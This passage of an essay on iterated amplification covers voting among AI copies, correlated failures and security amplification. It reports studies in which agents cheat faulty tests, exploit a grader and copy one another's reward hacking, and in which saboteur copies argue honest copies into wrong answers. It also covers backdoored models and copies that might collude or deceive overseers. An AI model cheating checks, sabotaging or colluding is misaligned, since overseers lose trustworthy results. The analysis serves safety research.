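*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) stresses that it matters where votes happen in tasks with thousands or millions of dependent steps. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and each goes wrong 1% of the time. A whole run succeeds about four times in 100,000, so voting among three complete runs is useless. A three-way vote at every step raises the success rate to 74%, and a five-way vote raises it to 99%.

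More possible answers can also help, because scattered wrong answers are easy to outvote. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2024) shows that with ten possible values and gates with very many inputs, reliable computation is possible at error rates approaching 90%. The noise in this result spreads errors evenly over the wrong values, whereas models with a shared misconception would all give the same wrong answer.

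Threshold results assume that faulty components can do only limited kinds of damage. A faulty gate can output the wrong bit, but it can't time its errors to do the most harm or change how the majority gate works. Gács's result allows a faulty component to move to any of its possible states, including the worst one, provided that faults are rare enough. But the component still has a small fixed set of states and can affect only its neighbours. A language model writes free text that the overseer and other copies read, so a bad copy can argue persuasively for a bad answer. A capable system therefore doesn't meet this assumption unless the overseer restricts what its copies can pass to one another.

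The wiring is another weak point. Von Neumann had to assume that the pattern of connections had no errors, and Gács needed a long, difficult proof to show that a machine could repair its own organisation. In amplification, the wiring corresponds to the way the overseer splits questions and combines answers, which can also be wrong.

**Redundancy overhead.** Even in circuits, the overhead of redundancy is not quite constant. For von Neumann's bundles, Tan and colleagues give a factor proportional to log(N/δ), where N is the size of the original circuit and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. This factor grows very slowly. Von Neumann's earlier method, which triples the machinery for each step of depth, would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates for a calculation 160 steps deep.

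Distillation reduces the number of calls that voting requires. Without it, tripling every call in a tree with ten branches and six levels would multiply the number of calls at the lowest level by 729. With it, one call to the new model replaces the whole tree, including its votes, so the overseer runs three copies only once per round. But the new model again gives a single answer, and the vote can't catch mistakes the model makes in learning, because they happen after the vote.

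### A round as a noisy circuit

The theorems still suggest a useful way to model a chain. Suppose the overseer makes ten calls, any of which can spoil the result, and replaces each with a vote among three independent copies. While errors are rare, each vote goes wrong with probability about 3p², so the ten together fail about 30p² of the time. If distillation adds an error b, then

p′ ≈ b + 30p²

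With b at 0.1%, a chain that starts with a 2% error rate falls to 1.3%, then 0.6%, then 0.2%, and settles just above 0.1%. A chain that starts at 4% rises to 4.9%, then 7.3%, and keeps rising. The threshold between these two outcomes is a starting error rate of about 3.2%. If b is above 0.83%, the error rate keeps rising however low it starts.

Shared faults can remove the threshold. Let s be the fraction of failures that hit all three copies at once. Voting can't correct these failures, and each of the ten calls can introduce one, which adds 10sp to the formula. When errors are rare, each round therefore multiplies the error rate by about 10s. If more than a tenth of failures are shared, errors grow from round to round however reliable the first system was.

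A separate checker may help where voting cannot. *Odds Law* (2026) derives a counterpart of the threshold theorem in which the quality of the checker replaces the quality of the gate. That quality is the ratio of the checker's pass rate for right answers to its pass rate for wrong ones. A checker that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a ratio of three, so each independent check an answer passes triples the odds that it is right. Checks that make the same mistakes add much less.

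None of this establishes that a real training chain has a threshold. In the theorems, ε is a fixed property of the gates, whereas a chain's error rates can change from round to round. A correct output is also defined as the one the same circuit would produce with perfect gates. So if the transit planner's way of splitting questions leaves out passengers who can't use stairs, perfect error correction would preserve that omission in every later system.

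## Lowering an agent's failure rate by combining copies of it

Von Neumann's majority gate compares bits, so it works only if correct copies give identical answers. In October 2016 Christiano proposed a voting scheme for agents whose good answers may differ. Its aim, which he called reliability amplification, is to combine copies of an agent that usually works into one that fails less often. This complements capability amplification, which combines weak agents into a slower but more able one. Capability amplification can also raise the failure rate, as the ten-decision example showed.

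### Three agents and an approval vote

The overseer samples three agents, each of which is benign with probability 1 − ε and otherwise works against the user. The agents talk, and then each proposes an action. They then vote, and each may approve any number of the three proposals. The group takes the action with the most approvals, breaking ties at random.

With ε at 1%, all three agents are good 97.03% of the time. Exactly one is bad 2.94% of the time, and two or three are bad 0.03% of the time. The scheme offers no protection against two bad agents, but that case is rare enough to accept. A single bad agent is about a hundred times as common, so the scheme stands or falls on what happens then. If q is the probability that the bad agent's proposal wins in that case, the group's failure rate is roughly

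3εq + 3ε²

Picking a proposal at random makes q one third, which leaves the failure rate unchanged at about 1%. If the bad proposal is chosen one time in ten, the rate falls to about 0.32%, and if it is never chosen, the rate falls to 0.03%.

The value of q depends on which proposals the two good agents approve. If each approves both good proposals and rejects the bad one, the bad proposal gets only its author's vote and loses. If each approves only its own proposal, all three tie, and the bad one wins a third of the time. In the worst case, both good agents approve all three proposals, and the bad agent wins by three votes to two by approving only its own. If that always happened, voting would raise the failure rate from 1% to about 3%, which is the chance that at least one of the three agents is bad.

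Christiano hoped that good agents could recognise good proposals at least slightly better than chance. The overseer could then repeat the procedure with groups of three in place of single agents. At q = 0.2, each repetition multiplies a small failure rate by about 0.6. Ten repetitions cut it to less than a hundredth of its starting value but require 3^10 = 59,049 agents. At q = 0, two repetitions with nine agents reduce a 1% failure rate to about one in 3.7 million.

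Talking before the vote lets good agents expose a bad proposal, but it also lets the bad agent persuade them. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage about the question to one or more of three copies of a language model. They compared a debate that ended in a vote with a majority vote among three copies that had the same passages but never spoke. With one misinformed copy, debate was never significantly better, and on moral judgements it lowered accuracy by 7 to 12 percentage points in all three models they tested. Debate did help when two or three copies were misinformed, by up to 24 points. At ε = 1%, one bad copy is more common than two or three, so debate helps only in the rare case.

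The misinformed copies in that experiment were not trying to deceive anyone, and software could compare their short answers. When software can compare the copies' answers, the result is a good reason to collect them before any discussion.

### Why agents are harder to combine than gates

Christiano illustrated the problem of differing answers with an agent that picks at random from 100 possible answers, 99 of them good and one bad. Three such agents give three different answers 97% of the time. If the good copies have no way to agree on one of the 99, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the others, so voting cannot bring the failure rate below 1%. Approval voting helps because an agent can approve a good proposal it would not have made itself, but it must still recognise that the proposal is good.

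Copies of a language model can struggle to agree on an option even when every option is acceptable. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each copy in a group a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to agree on any one of those numbers within 50 rounds of messages. No copy had a reason to prefer its own number. The groups succeeded in 41.6% of 600 runs, and groups of sixteen did worse (33.3%) than groups of four (46.6%). The larger of the two models tested, with 14 billion parameters, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs. Its success rate was 75.4% when the instructions did not mention saboteurs and 59.1% when they mentioned that some might be present, although none were.

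When Berdoz and colleagues added saboteurs, most of the groups that failed ran out of time, and few settled on an invalid number. Both models were small by current standards, so stronger ones may well do better. A stalled group is safer than one that takes a bad action, but it produces no training data for the next system. Christiano's random tie-break avoids stalling, but it sometimes picks the bad proposal.

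The scheme also assumes that the agents are roughly equal in ability. Christiano's extreme case is a group of two friendly humans and one malicious superintelligence, which would probably get its way despite having only one vote. Its own proposal wouldn't need to win, because when the humans' two proposals have two approvals each, it can break the tie in favour of one with a flaw that the humans missed. Good agents can counter an equally able opponent by preferring the better proposal, but they can't guard against flaws too subtle for them to see.

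Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, tested a much milder imbalance. Two copies of one language model solved mathematics problems alongside a different model told to defend a plausible wrong answer. The copies then revised their answers after reading the others' work. When the saboteur was normally less accurate than the copies, the share of correct answers that the copies abandoned was only 0.4 percentage points higher than in a group of three honest copies. When it was normally more accurate, the share was 10.2 points higher. The first average covers only three pairings of models, and the second only six. With honest instructions, the more accurate partners raised the copies' accuracy by 9.6 points, so copies that learned to ignore such partners would lose that benefit.

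A bad copy can lead other copies of the same model into errors, even though they should all have similar abilities. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues had two honest copies of a model debate a saboteur copy for five rounds. They measured how often, on problems that every honest copy got right at the start, at least one had switched to a wrong answer by the end. For Llama-3.1-70B, this happened 13.6% of the time in an all-honest group and 30.8% of the time with a saboteur. For GPT-4.1, the rate barely changed on the same problems, from 8.7% to 9.1%, but rose from 0.4% to 7.3% on science questions. Replacing one honest Llama copy with an honest model of another kind lowered the Llama figure to 6.1%. The replacement was also much better at these problems, so the improvement doesn't come from variety alone.

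Arguing also takes time. An agent with a day to choose an action might spend half of it criticising the other proposals, so the group's choice would rest on half a day's thought. Logic gates don't have this problem, because a gate works just as well when a designer puts two copies beside it. Christiano did not know whether a group could make up for the lost time.

Tasks with several steps raise another problem, because a first step may make sense only as part of a plan. Suppose one transit planner proposes buying land for a tram depot, another proposes redrawing the bus routes, and a third proposes surveying passengers. If the group votes to buy the land, every later step depends on a tram plan that only one planner fully understands. If that planner is the bad one, the other two can't continue the plan or judge the next proposal. Christiano concluded that the agents must be able to write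 a joint plan that the others can continue if one of them fails.

### Gaining capability without losing reliability

Reliability amplification therefore costs some capability, and capability amplification costs some reliability. Whether a chain can gain both depends on the rates of exchange. Suppose that one step of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R and lowers capability by Δ, and that one step of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and raises capability by Δ′. After m steps of reliability amplification and n steps of capability amplification,

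change in capability = nΔ′ − mΔ

new failure rate = old failure rate × R′^n / R^m

Capability rises if m/n is less than Δ′/Δ. The failure rate falls if m/n is greater than log R′/log R. Some mixture satisfies both requirements only if log R′/log R is less than Δ′/Δ, which rearranges to Christiano's condition:

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

In words, capability amplification must gain more capability for each tenfold rise in failures than reliability amplification gives up for each tenfold cut.

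If R = R′ = 10, Δ = 2 and Δ′ = 3, the condition holds, because with logarithms to base 10 it becomes 3 > 2. Five steps of reliability amplification and four of capability amplification then raise capability by 12 − 10 = 2 and divide the failure rate by ten. If R is 2 instead, the right-hand side becomes 2/0.301, or about 6.6, and the condition fails. Undoing one tenfold rise in failures now takes four steps of reliability amplification, which lower capability by 8 units, while the step that caused the rise added only 3.

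With these values, R must exceed about 4.6. When the failure rate is very small, the vote divides it by about 1/(3q), so the bad proposal must win in fewer than about one in fourteen of the groups with exactly one bad agent, which is a much stricter requirement than beating chance.

Christiano thought the condition quite plausible but not certain. It treats capability as a single quantity and assumes that every step has the same effect, but overseers may find subtle sabotage harder to recognise as the tasks grow. The mixture also has to use little enough compute to be practical for training the next system. If each capability step makes ten calls and each reliability step makes three, the five-and-four mixture takes 10^4 × 3^5 calls, or about 2.4 million, to produce one answer. Distilling between steps would reduce that number.

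The outlook is much better if the bad proposal never wins, because a vote then takes ε to about 3ε². Suppose it takes N steps of capability amplification to more than recover the capability that one vote costs. N depends on Δ and Δ′ but not on ε. Those steps multiply the failure rate by R′^N, so the whole cycle reduces failures whenever

3ε² × R′^N < ε, or ε < 1/(3R′^N)

However large R′^N is, a small enough ε satisfies this. With Δ = 2, Δ′ = 3 and R′ = 10, one capability step is enough. The cycle then takes ε to 30ε², so the failure rate falls only if it starts below 3.3%. This matches the earlier model of a round with voting, if that model's distillation error is left out. Each cycle also gains a unit of capability. But the starting failure rate may need to be very low. If each vote lowered capability by 20 units instead of 2, it would take seven capability steps to recover them, and the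 starting failure rate would have to be below one in 30 million.

Christiano called the reduction to ε² the best case and thought real agents would more likely cut failures by a constant factor. The formula for the vote shows why. Once ε is smaller than q, most of the remaining failures come from groups in which a single bad agent won, and reducing ε further does not improve R.

### A million steps without an error

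Voting has had its most striking success on a task with none of the complications that worried Christiano. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models could reliably write out a whole solution only for puzzles with up to five or six disks.

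The researchers' system, MAKER, made separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, for every move. Each call gave the model the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position. Software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then passed that answer to the next step. It discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) or broke the required format. MAKER completed the run with every move correct.

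If a single vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same rival, the right answer reaches a lead of k first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 99% and a lead of k = 3, the chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves without an error is 34%. A lead of four raises it to 99%. The lead a task needs grows with the logarithm of its length, so very long tasks need only a few more votes per step than short ones. This holds only if p is above one half.

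The puzzle suited voting in several ways. Each step had one right answer, so software could count matching votes. The written position contained everything a new call needed, so no copy relied on a plan that the others lacked. Copies never read one another's arguments, and none worked against the group. Mistakes were also rare, and in two trial runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times.

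In the full run, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain. Throwing out suspicious answers removed many of these cases. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, compared with roughly one in a thousand for shorter ones. One step needed 18 votes. In the published losing answers, the model had read a stack from the wrong end and moved disk 13. It then wrote the resulting position in one of two ways, which split the wrong votes between two candidates.

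Similar work shows how much depends on these conditions. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) also splits tasks into small steps and votes on each one. It assumes that errors are independent, that each copy is wrong less than half the time, and that wrong copies don't converge on the same answer. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) finds that MAKER's structure matches the paper's theory of error correction. The theory excludes general debate because debate messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

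The researchers also gave MAKER its strategy in advance, whereas an overseer in iterated amplification has to work out how to split each question. They tested a version closer to iterated amplification on multiplication. Some copies proposed ways to split a problem, others voted on the proposals, and a second vote decided how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but each product has a single right answer, unlike a transit plan.

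### Steps that most copies get wrong

Step-by-step voting failed on a puzzle that takes fewer than 200 moves. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, in which equal numbers of red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. The model was again given the strategy, and the first answer to lead by three votes was accepted at each step. OpenAI's o4-mini completed 76% of runs with 11 checkers of each color, 16% with 12, and none with 13, a puzzle that takes 195 moves.

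The model handled most moves almost perfectly but got a few wrong more than half the time. On two of the hardest, its usual mistake was to drop one checker from a long block of the same colour. Collecting more votes on such moves makes the wrong answer more likely to win. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right and otherwise goes to the same wrong answer, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and less than 2% of the time when it needs a lead of ten.

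Pushkin and Abbé got past many of these steps by giving the model more context. When the first votes on a move disagreed, they prompted it for eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. They discarded any sequence that contradicted moves already made, then counted which move each remaining sequence implied at the disputed step. With this method, o4-mini completed every run with 11 checkers a side, 56% of runs with 12 and 76% with 13. At 13, it used nearly five times as many tokens as plain voting.

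The method looks ahead only when the first votes disagree, so it misses unanimous mistakes. With 17 checkers a side, 17 first votes from GPT-5.2 agreed on a wrong move so often that almost every run would have failed. Raising the number of first votes to 70 made it more likely that at least one would differ, and the model then completed 80% of runs.

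## Testing whether the copies fail together

In Checkers Jumping, 17 votes from the same model often went to the same wrong move. A fault that makes several copies fail together is called a common-cause failure, and voting can't remove it. Suppose each copy of a model fails 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures happen in every copy at once. Whenever a shared failure occurs, the vote is unanimous and wrong, so the error rate can't fall below 0.1%.

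| Copies voting | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.030% | 0.124% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 0.100% |

With three copies, about four fifths of the remaining failures are already shared, so a fourth or fifth copy adds little. A tenth was also the shared fraction above which errors grow from round to round in the earlier model with ten votes per round.

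A shared fault can also make errors likely rather than certain, as when a confusing question leads each copy to a probable mistake. *Odds Law* proves that as more copies vote, the error rate approaches the share of situations in which each copy is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose copies are right 99% of the time on nine questions in ten, but only 40% of the time on the tenth. A single copy is wrong 6.9% of the time. A vote of three lowers this to 6.5%, but a very large vote raises it to 10%, because the majority then gets every hard question wrong. If each copy were instead right 60% of the time on the hard questions, a large enough vote would get them right.

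The same paper gives a rule of thumb for how much extra copies help. If the errors of n copies have an average correlation of γ, their vote share is only as steady as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent copies. At an average correlation of 0.1, the vote share of a thousand copies is about as steady as that of ten independent ones.

### Estimating the shared part

Developers can estimate the shared part by running two copies on the same test. If one fails F₁ of T questions, the other fails F₂, and their failures are independent, both should fail on about F₁F₂/T questions. For example, two copies that each fail 100 of 10,000 questions should fail together about once. If they fail together 11 times, that is about ten more than expected by chance, so roughly a tenth of each copy's failures are shared. The test has to be large, because at that rate 300 questions would produce only about 0.3 joint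 failures on average.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) applied this comparison to programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 contest problems. On average, about 66% of the pairs of programs for a problem failed the same tests significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. The figure was 72% on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Some of this overlap may exist only because certain tests are harder than others, but shared failures make the vote fail whatever their cause.

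A vote among three programs raised the chance of passing every test from 88% to 90%, which was 43% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. A vote among five programs achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, as they would with copies of a distilled model, the figures were 27% for three programs and 24% for five.

Varying the prompt style barely helped. Three programs written with the same style of prompt achieved 41% of the possible improvement, and three with mixed styles achieved 44%. Mixing programming languages raised the figure from 37% to 44%. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying mistake, so counting joint failures on a small test could miss a common cause.

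### Whether different models make different mistakes

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers at two universities to write the same missile-defence program without talking to one another. These human-written programs also failed together far more often than chance predicts. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed an entry test. On a million random inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

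Most of the faulty programs failed on the same geometry problem. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 across all possible groups of three. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the single-program total, and a majority vote easily overrules one bad program. The worst groups still failed 419 times, which was also the number of joint failures within each language.

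When two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, pairs that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. In this larger group, a shared developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and a shared architecture with about 8. More accurate models also agreed more in their mistakes, even when they had different developers and architectures. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a vote among them may catch a smaller share of those mistakes.

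Kim and colleagues found a related problem when one model grades another's answers. The grader accepts wrong answers that match its own, so it tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer. An overseer who uses an earlier version of a system to check the new one should expect this bias.

Two tests show how little combining different models can add. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting offered no way to tell which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the rule of thumb above, those three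 models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

Choosing models by measured differences in their answers may reduce shared failures more than choosing models from different companies. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a compression program could shrink their answers together, which reveals shared patterns in the text. On ten separate benchmarks, the most different pairs had 48% less correlated failure than the most similar pairs. There was almost no such difference when models were compared by the meaning of their answers. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would explain, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing such pairs improves a vote. These studies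 also compare finished models, so they cannot isolate the effect of different training data.

Even a well-chosen mixture can't correct a fault in the question itself. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this point about software specifications, and recommends measuring independence again after every model update. In amplification, the overseer's wording of a subquestion serves as the specification. Every round also produces a new model, so independence measured in round three is weak evidence of independence in round four.

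### Copies that pick up faults from one another

Copies that fail independently when tested alone may fail together when they can read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report that the test was faulty. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test.

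When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared, labeled record of their teammates' code. Software accepted any code that passed the visible tests, including the cheats. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A majority vote can be less reliable than a single copy if the copies imitate one another's cheating. Suppose three copies each have a 4% chance of cheating on a first draft. If they never see one another's drafts, a majority cheats about 0.5% of the time. If they read the drafts, see any cheat marked as accepted and then copy it 94% of the time, a majority cheats about 11% of the time.

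Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but cheating also began without one. In the first round of one team experiment, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. In a further test, Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents not given it. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports a separate case in which one of 100 Gemini agents working on mathematical conjectures found a way to exploit the grader. The exploit spread in 27 minutes, although about a quarter of the agents reported it.

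Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them how to pass a test that every correct solution fails. Hiding rejected work might therefore help more than labelling it, though Vaid did not test this.

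Warnings worked best when they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had already accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see six neighbours' work, cheating on the first problem reached 30% when honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings.

The cheating did not spread to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The tasks were also limited to programming problems with one faulty test.

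The habit of cheating weakened when agents lost their context. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Distillation could make the habit permanent by training a new system on the accepted answers. Vaid leaves open whether this would produce lasting misalignment.

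### Errors that no copy can recognise

Some critics of iterated amplification argue that voting misses the most important errors. A vote compares copies with one another, so if all of them have learned the same subtle mistake, they agree on it, and the next system learns it as a correct answer.

Suppose every copy assumes that passengers lose no time when they change trains. Each forecast then favours designs that make passengers change often. The planner asks ten copies and takes their agreement as confirmation. In the next round, the same assumption affects the comparison of routes, the choice of station sites and the twenty-year budget. Voting can hide the problem, because it removes the occasional odd answer that might have made the planner suspicious.

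The objection is more serious for corrigibility, a disposition to help overseers notice and correct mistakes. A new system learns this disposition from examples of corrigible behaviour, and a slightly wrong version may fit every example. If the system learns that version, its copies become the standard for the next round. Voting keeps each system close to its predecessor, but it doesn't stop this drift away from the original human.

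This argument doesn't prove that hidden errors must grow, since an error may stay the same size or become obvious once it affects enough answers. The strongest objection to the argument is that an error is hidden only from particular checkers. Data from a real railway would show passengers avoiding routes that require changing trains, no matter how many copies had predicted otherwise. *Odds Law* proves that no number of checks based on the same evidence can outperform the best possible decision from that evidence. A useful check therefore has to add new evidence, such as a measurement or the result of running a program.

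An error can become easier to find as it spreads. An outside check of 100 random answers has a 99.4% chance of including at least one affected answer if the error affects 5% of answers, but only a 1% chance if it affects one in 10,000.

The reply succeeds only if the check can recognise this kind of error and either happens before distillation or leads to retraining. Developers must also trace the fault to its source, since deleting one bad forecast would leave the assumption about train changes in all the others. This is realistic for passenger numbers but much harder for a judgement about how to weigh cost against poorer service, because no measurement gives the right answer. The objection therefore remains strong for values and for predictions that nobody can test in time.

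### Safety methods with the same weaknesses

Developers who accept that voting has limits might add other safety methods. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether those methods would fail together too. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and any one of them is enough to prevent harm, all ten would fail at once in only one in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together.

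Dung and Mai compare seven alignment methods against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and using a weak supervisor to train a stronger model share nearly all their weaknesses. Using all three may therefore add much less protection than using three independent methods would. Debate and representation engineering, which detects and alters concepts inside a model, have more complementary weaknesses. Six of the seven methods depend on a model generalising safely from its training to new situations.

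Iterated amplification does well in Dung and Mai's summary, which lists only two weaknesses: its high cost and the risk of unsafe generalisation. That rating looks generous, because their own discussion says that copies working on different subquestions might deceive the overseer or collude. They also assume that the method avoids pretraining on large amounts of text, which would not hold for a chain that starts from an existing language model. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and the ratings are their judgements rather than measured failure rates.

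A similar worry applies to AI systems that do alignment research. Human researchers catch many errors because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another's work. If copies of one model design a safety method, choose the tests and review the results, one blind spot can affect every stage. Much of this work also consists of small judgements, such as which results look odd enough to investigate, and reviewers can't check each one.

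One reply is that people will keep reviewing the important results for some time and can instruct the models to avoid any mistakes the reviewers find. This works only if reviewers can recognise the mistakes and have time to look for them. An evaluator could test both by planting known flaws in some of the research and counting how many the reviewers catch without help from the model that produced it.

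## Making harmful inputs harder to find

Voting can't help when the same input makes every copy fail. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives the example of a clever argument that convinces one copy to sabotage the group's work. If ten copies read the argument, it convinces all ten. He calls any input with this effect an attack.

His proposed remedy, security amplification, means changing a system so that inputs which make it fail become harder to find.

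### Why difficulty matters more than frequency

The share of all inputs that cause failure is a poor measure of security, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax office that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The model is 90% accurate on ordinary returns, but its maker has built in a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets anyone with a secret key alter a return slightly so that it passes. Such altered returns almost never occur by chance, so an accuracy test wouldn't reveal the backdoor, but anyone with the key can produce them at will. Goldwasser and three other researchers proved in 2022 that a maker can hide some backdoors so well that detecting them would require breaking standard encryption.

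Christiano therefore measures security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly. If the search would take more time than any attacker has, nobody will encounter such an input in practice.

The same measure limits how many options an overseer can safely search. A planner who has a system rate ten million transit designs and builds the top-rated one may end up with a design that the system rated far too highly. If the system would overrate one design in 100 million this way, a search of ten million has about a 10% chance of including one, and a search of a billion would include about ten.

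### How many rounds it takes

Christiano's plan alternates security amplification with distillation, so that each new system learns from a group that is harder to attack than the system before it. The first system inherits the weaknesses of the human it imitates. The plan works only if this first system is already fairly secure, much as voting reduces errors only if the starting error rate is below a threshold.

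Christiano thought a careful, well-briefed human overseer would probably be secure enough. One person testing a question every 30 seconds during working hours can test about 200,000 a year, so ten people can test two million. He guessed that testers who deliberately look for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random testing would, so ten testers could cover the equivalent of 100 million random questions. His intuition was that it is fairly safe to assume that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack on such an overseer, but fairly unsafe to assume this of 10³⁰.

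Suppose it takes 10⁸ tries to find an attack on the first system, and the developers want it to take 10²⁰. They need 12 rounds if each round multiplies the number of tries by ten, or 40 if each round doubles it. If each round instead added another 10⁸ tries, they would need about a trillion rounds, which is why Christiano requires every round to multiply the number of tries.

The multiplication applies only to weaknesses that came from the human. Distillation can introduce others, such as strings that look meaningless to a person but reliably make a network misbehave. An attacker will use whichever weakness is cheapest to find, so

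cost after n rounds = min(10^(8+n), L)

where L is the cost of finding a weakness that the learning method introduces. If L is 10¹², security stops improving after four rounds. The next amplification step may protect against that weakness, but the distillation after it can create another. Developers would have to raise L by other means, such as training on inputs that testers have used to break the system, and test separately which weaknesses each new system inherits.

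### Meta-execution

Christiano's method for amplifying security was meta-execution. Many copies of an agent answer a question together, and none of them sees the whole input. The copies exchange messages made of short text and pointers. A pointer is a label, such as [1], that a copy can pass on without reading what it stands for.

Suppose a transit planner receives a 300-page proposal for a tram line. The first copy of the AI system receives only the question "What should the planner do about [1]?", where [1] stands for the proposal. It can open a small part of [1], create another copy, send a copy a question, or finish with a reply. It might ask one copy to find the cost estimate, receive the pointer [2], and ask another copy whether [2] is high for a line of length [3]. Each copy has a limited budget of these operations and must give part of it to any copy it consults.

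Only the copies that open pieces of the proposal read the attacker's own words. The rest read messages from other copies, which try not to write anything harmful. The attacker therefore needs words that still produce a harmful message after the copies have processed them.

*universality and security amplification* turns this hope into a rough argument about complexity. It defines the complexity of a question Q as

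k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

where µ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person, asked for a random question, would come up with Q. With logarithms to base 2, a question that turns up once in 10⁸ tries has a complexity of about 27 bits, and each further factor of ten adds 3.3 bits. If the group can keep splitting questions until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack on one copy, no copy ever meets an attack.

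A subquestion is not always simpler than the question it came from. One way to invent a question is to think of a larger one and pick one of its N subquestions. If the person does this half the time, each larger question that leads to a given subquestion adds 1/(2N) of its own probability to the subquestion's. The subquestion is therefore more probable, and so simpler, than the original if more than 2N equally likely questions could have led to it. With 16 subquestions, that means more than 32 possible originals, so the subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original. "What does a kilometre of tram track cost?" easily meets this condition, because it could belong to hundreds of larger questions. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition of complexity and hoped for a better one.

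### A phrase, an argument and an intuition

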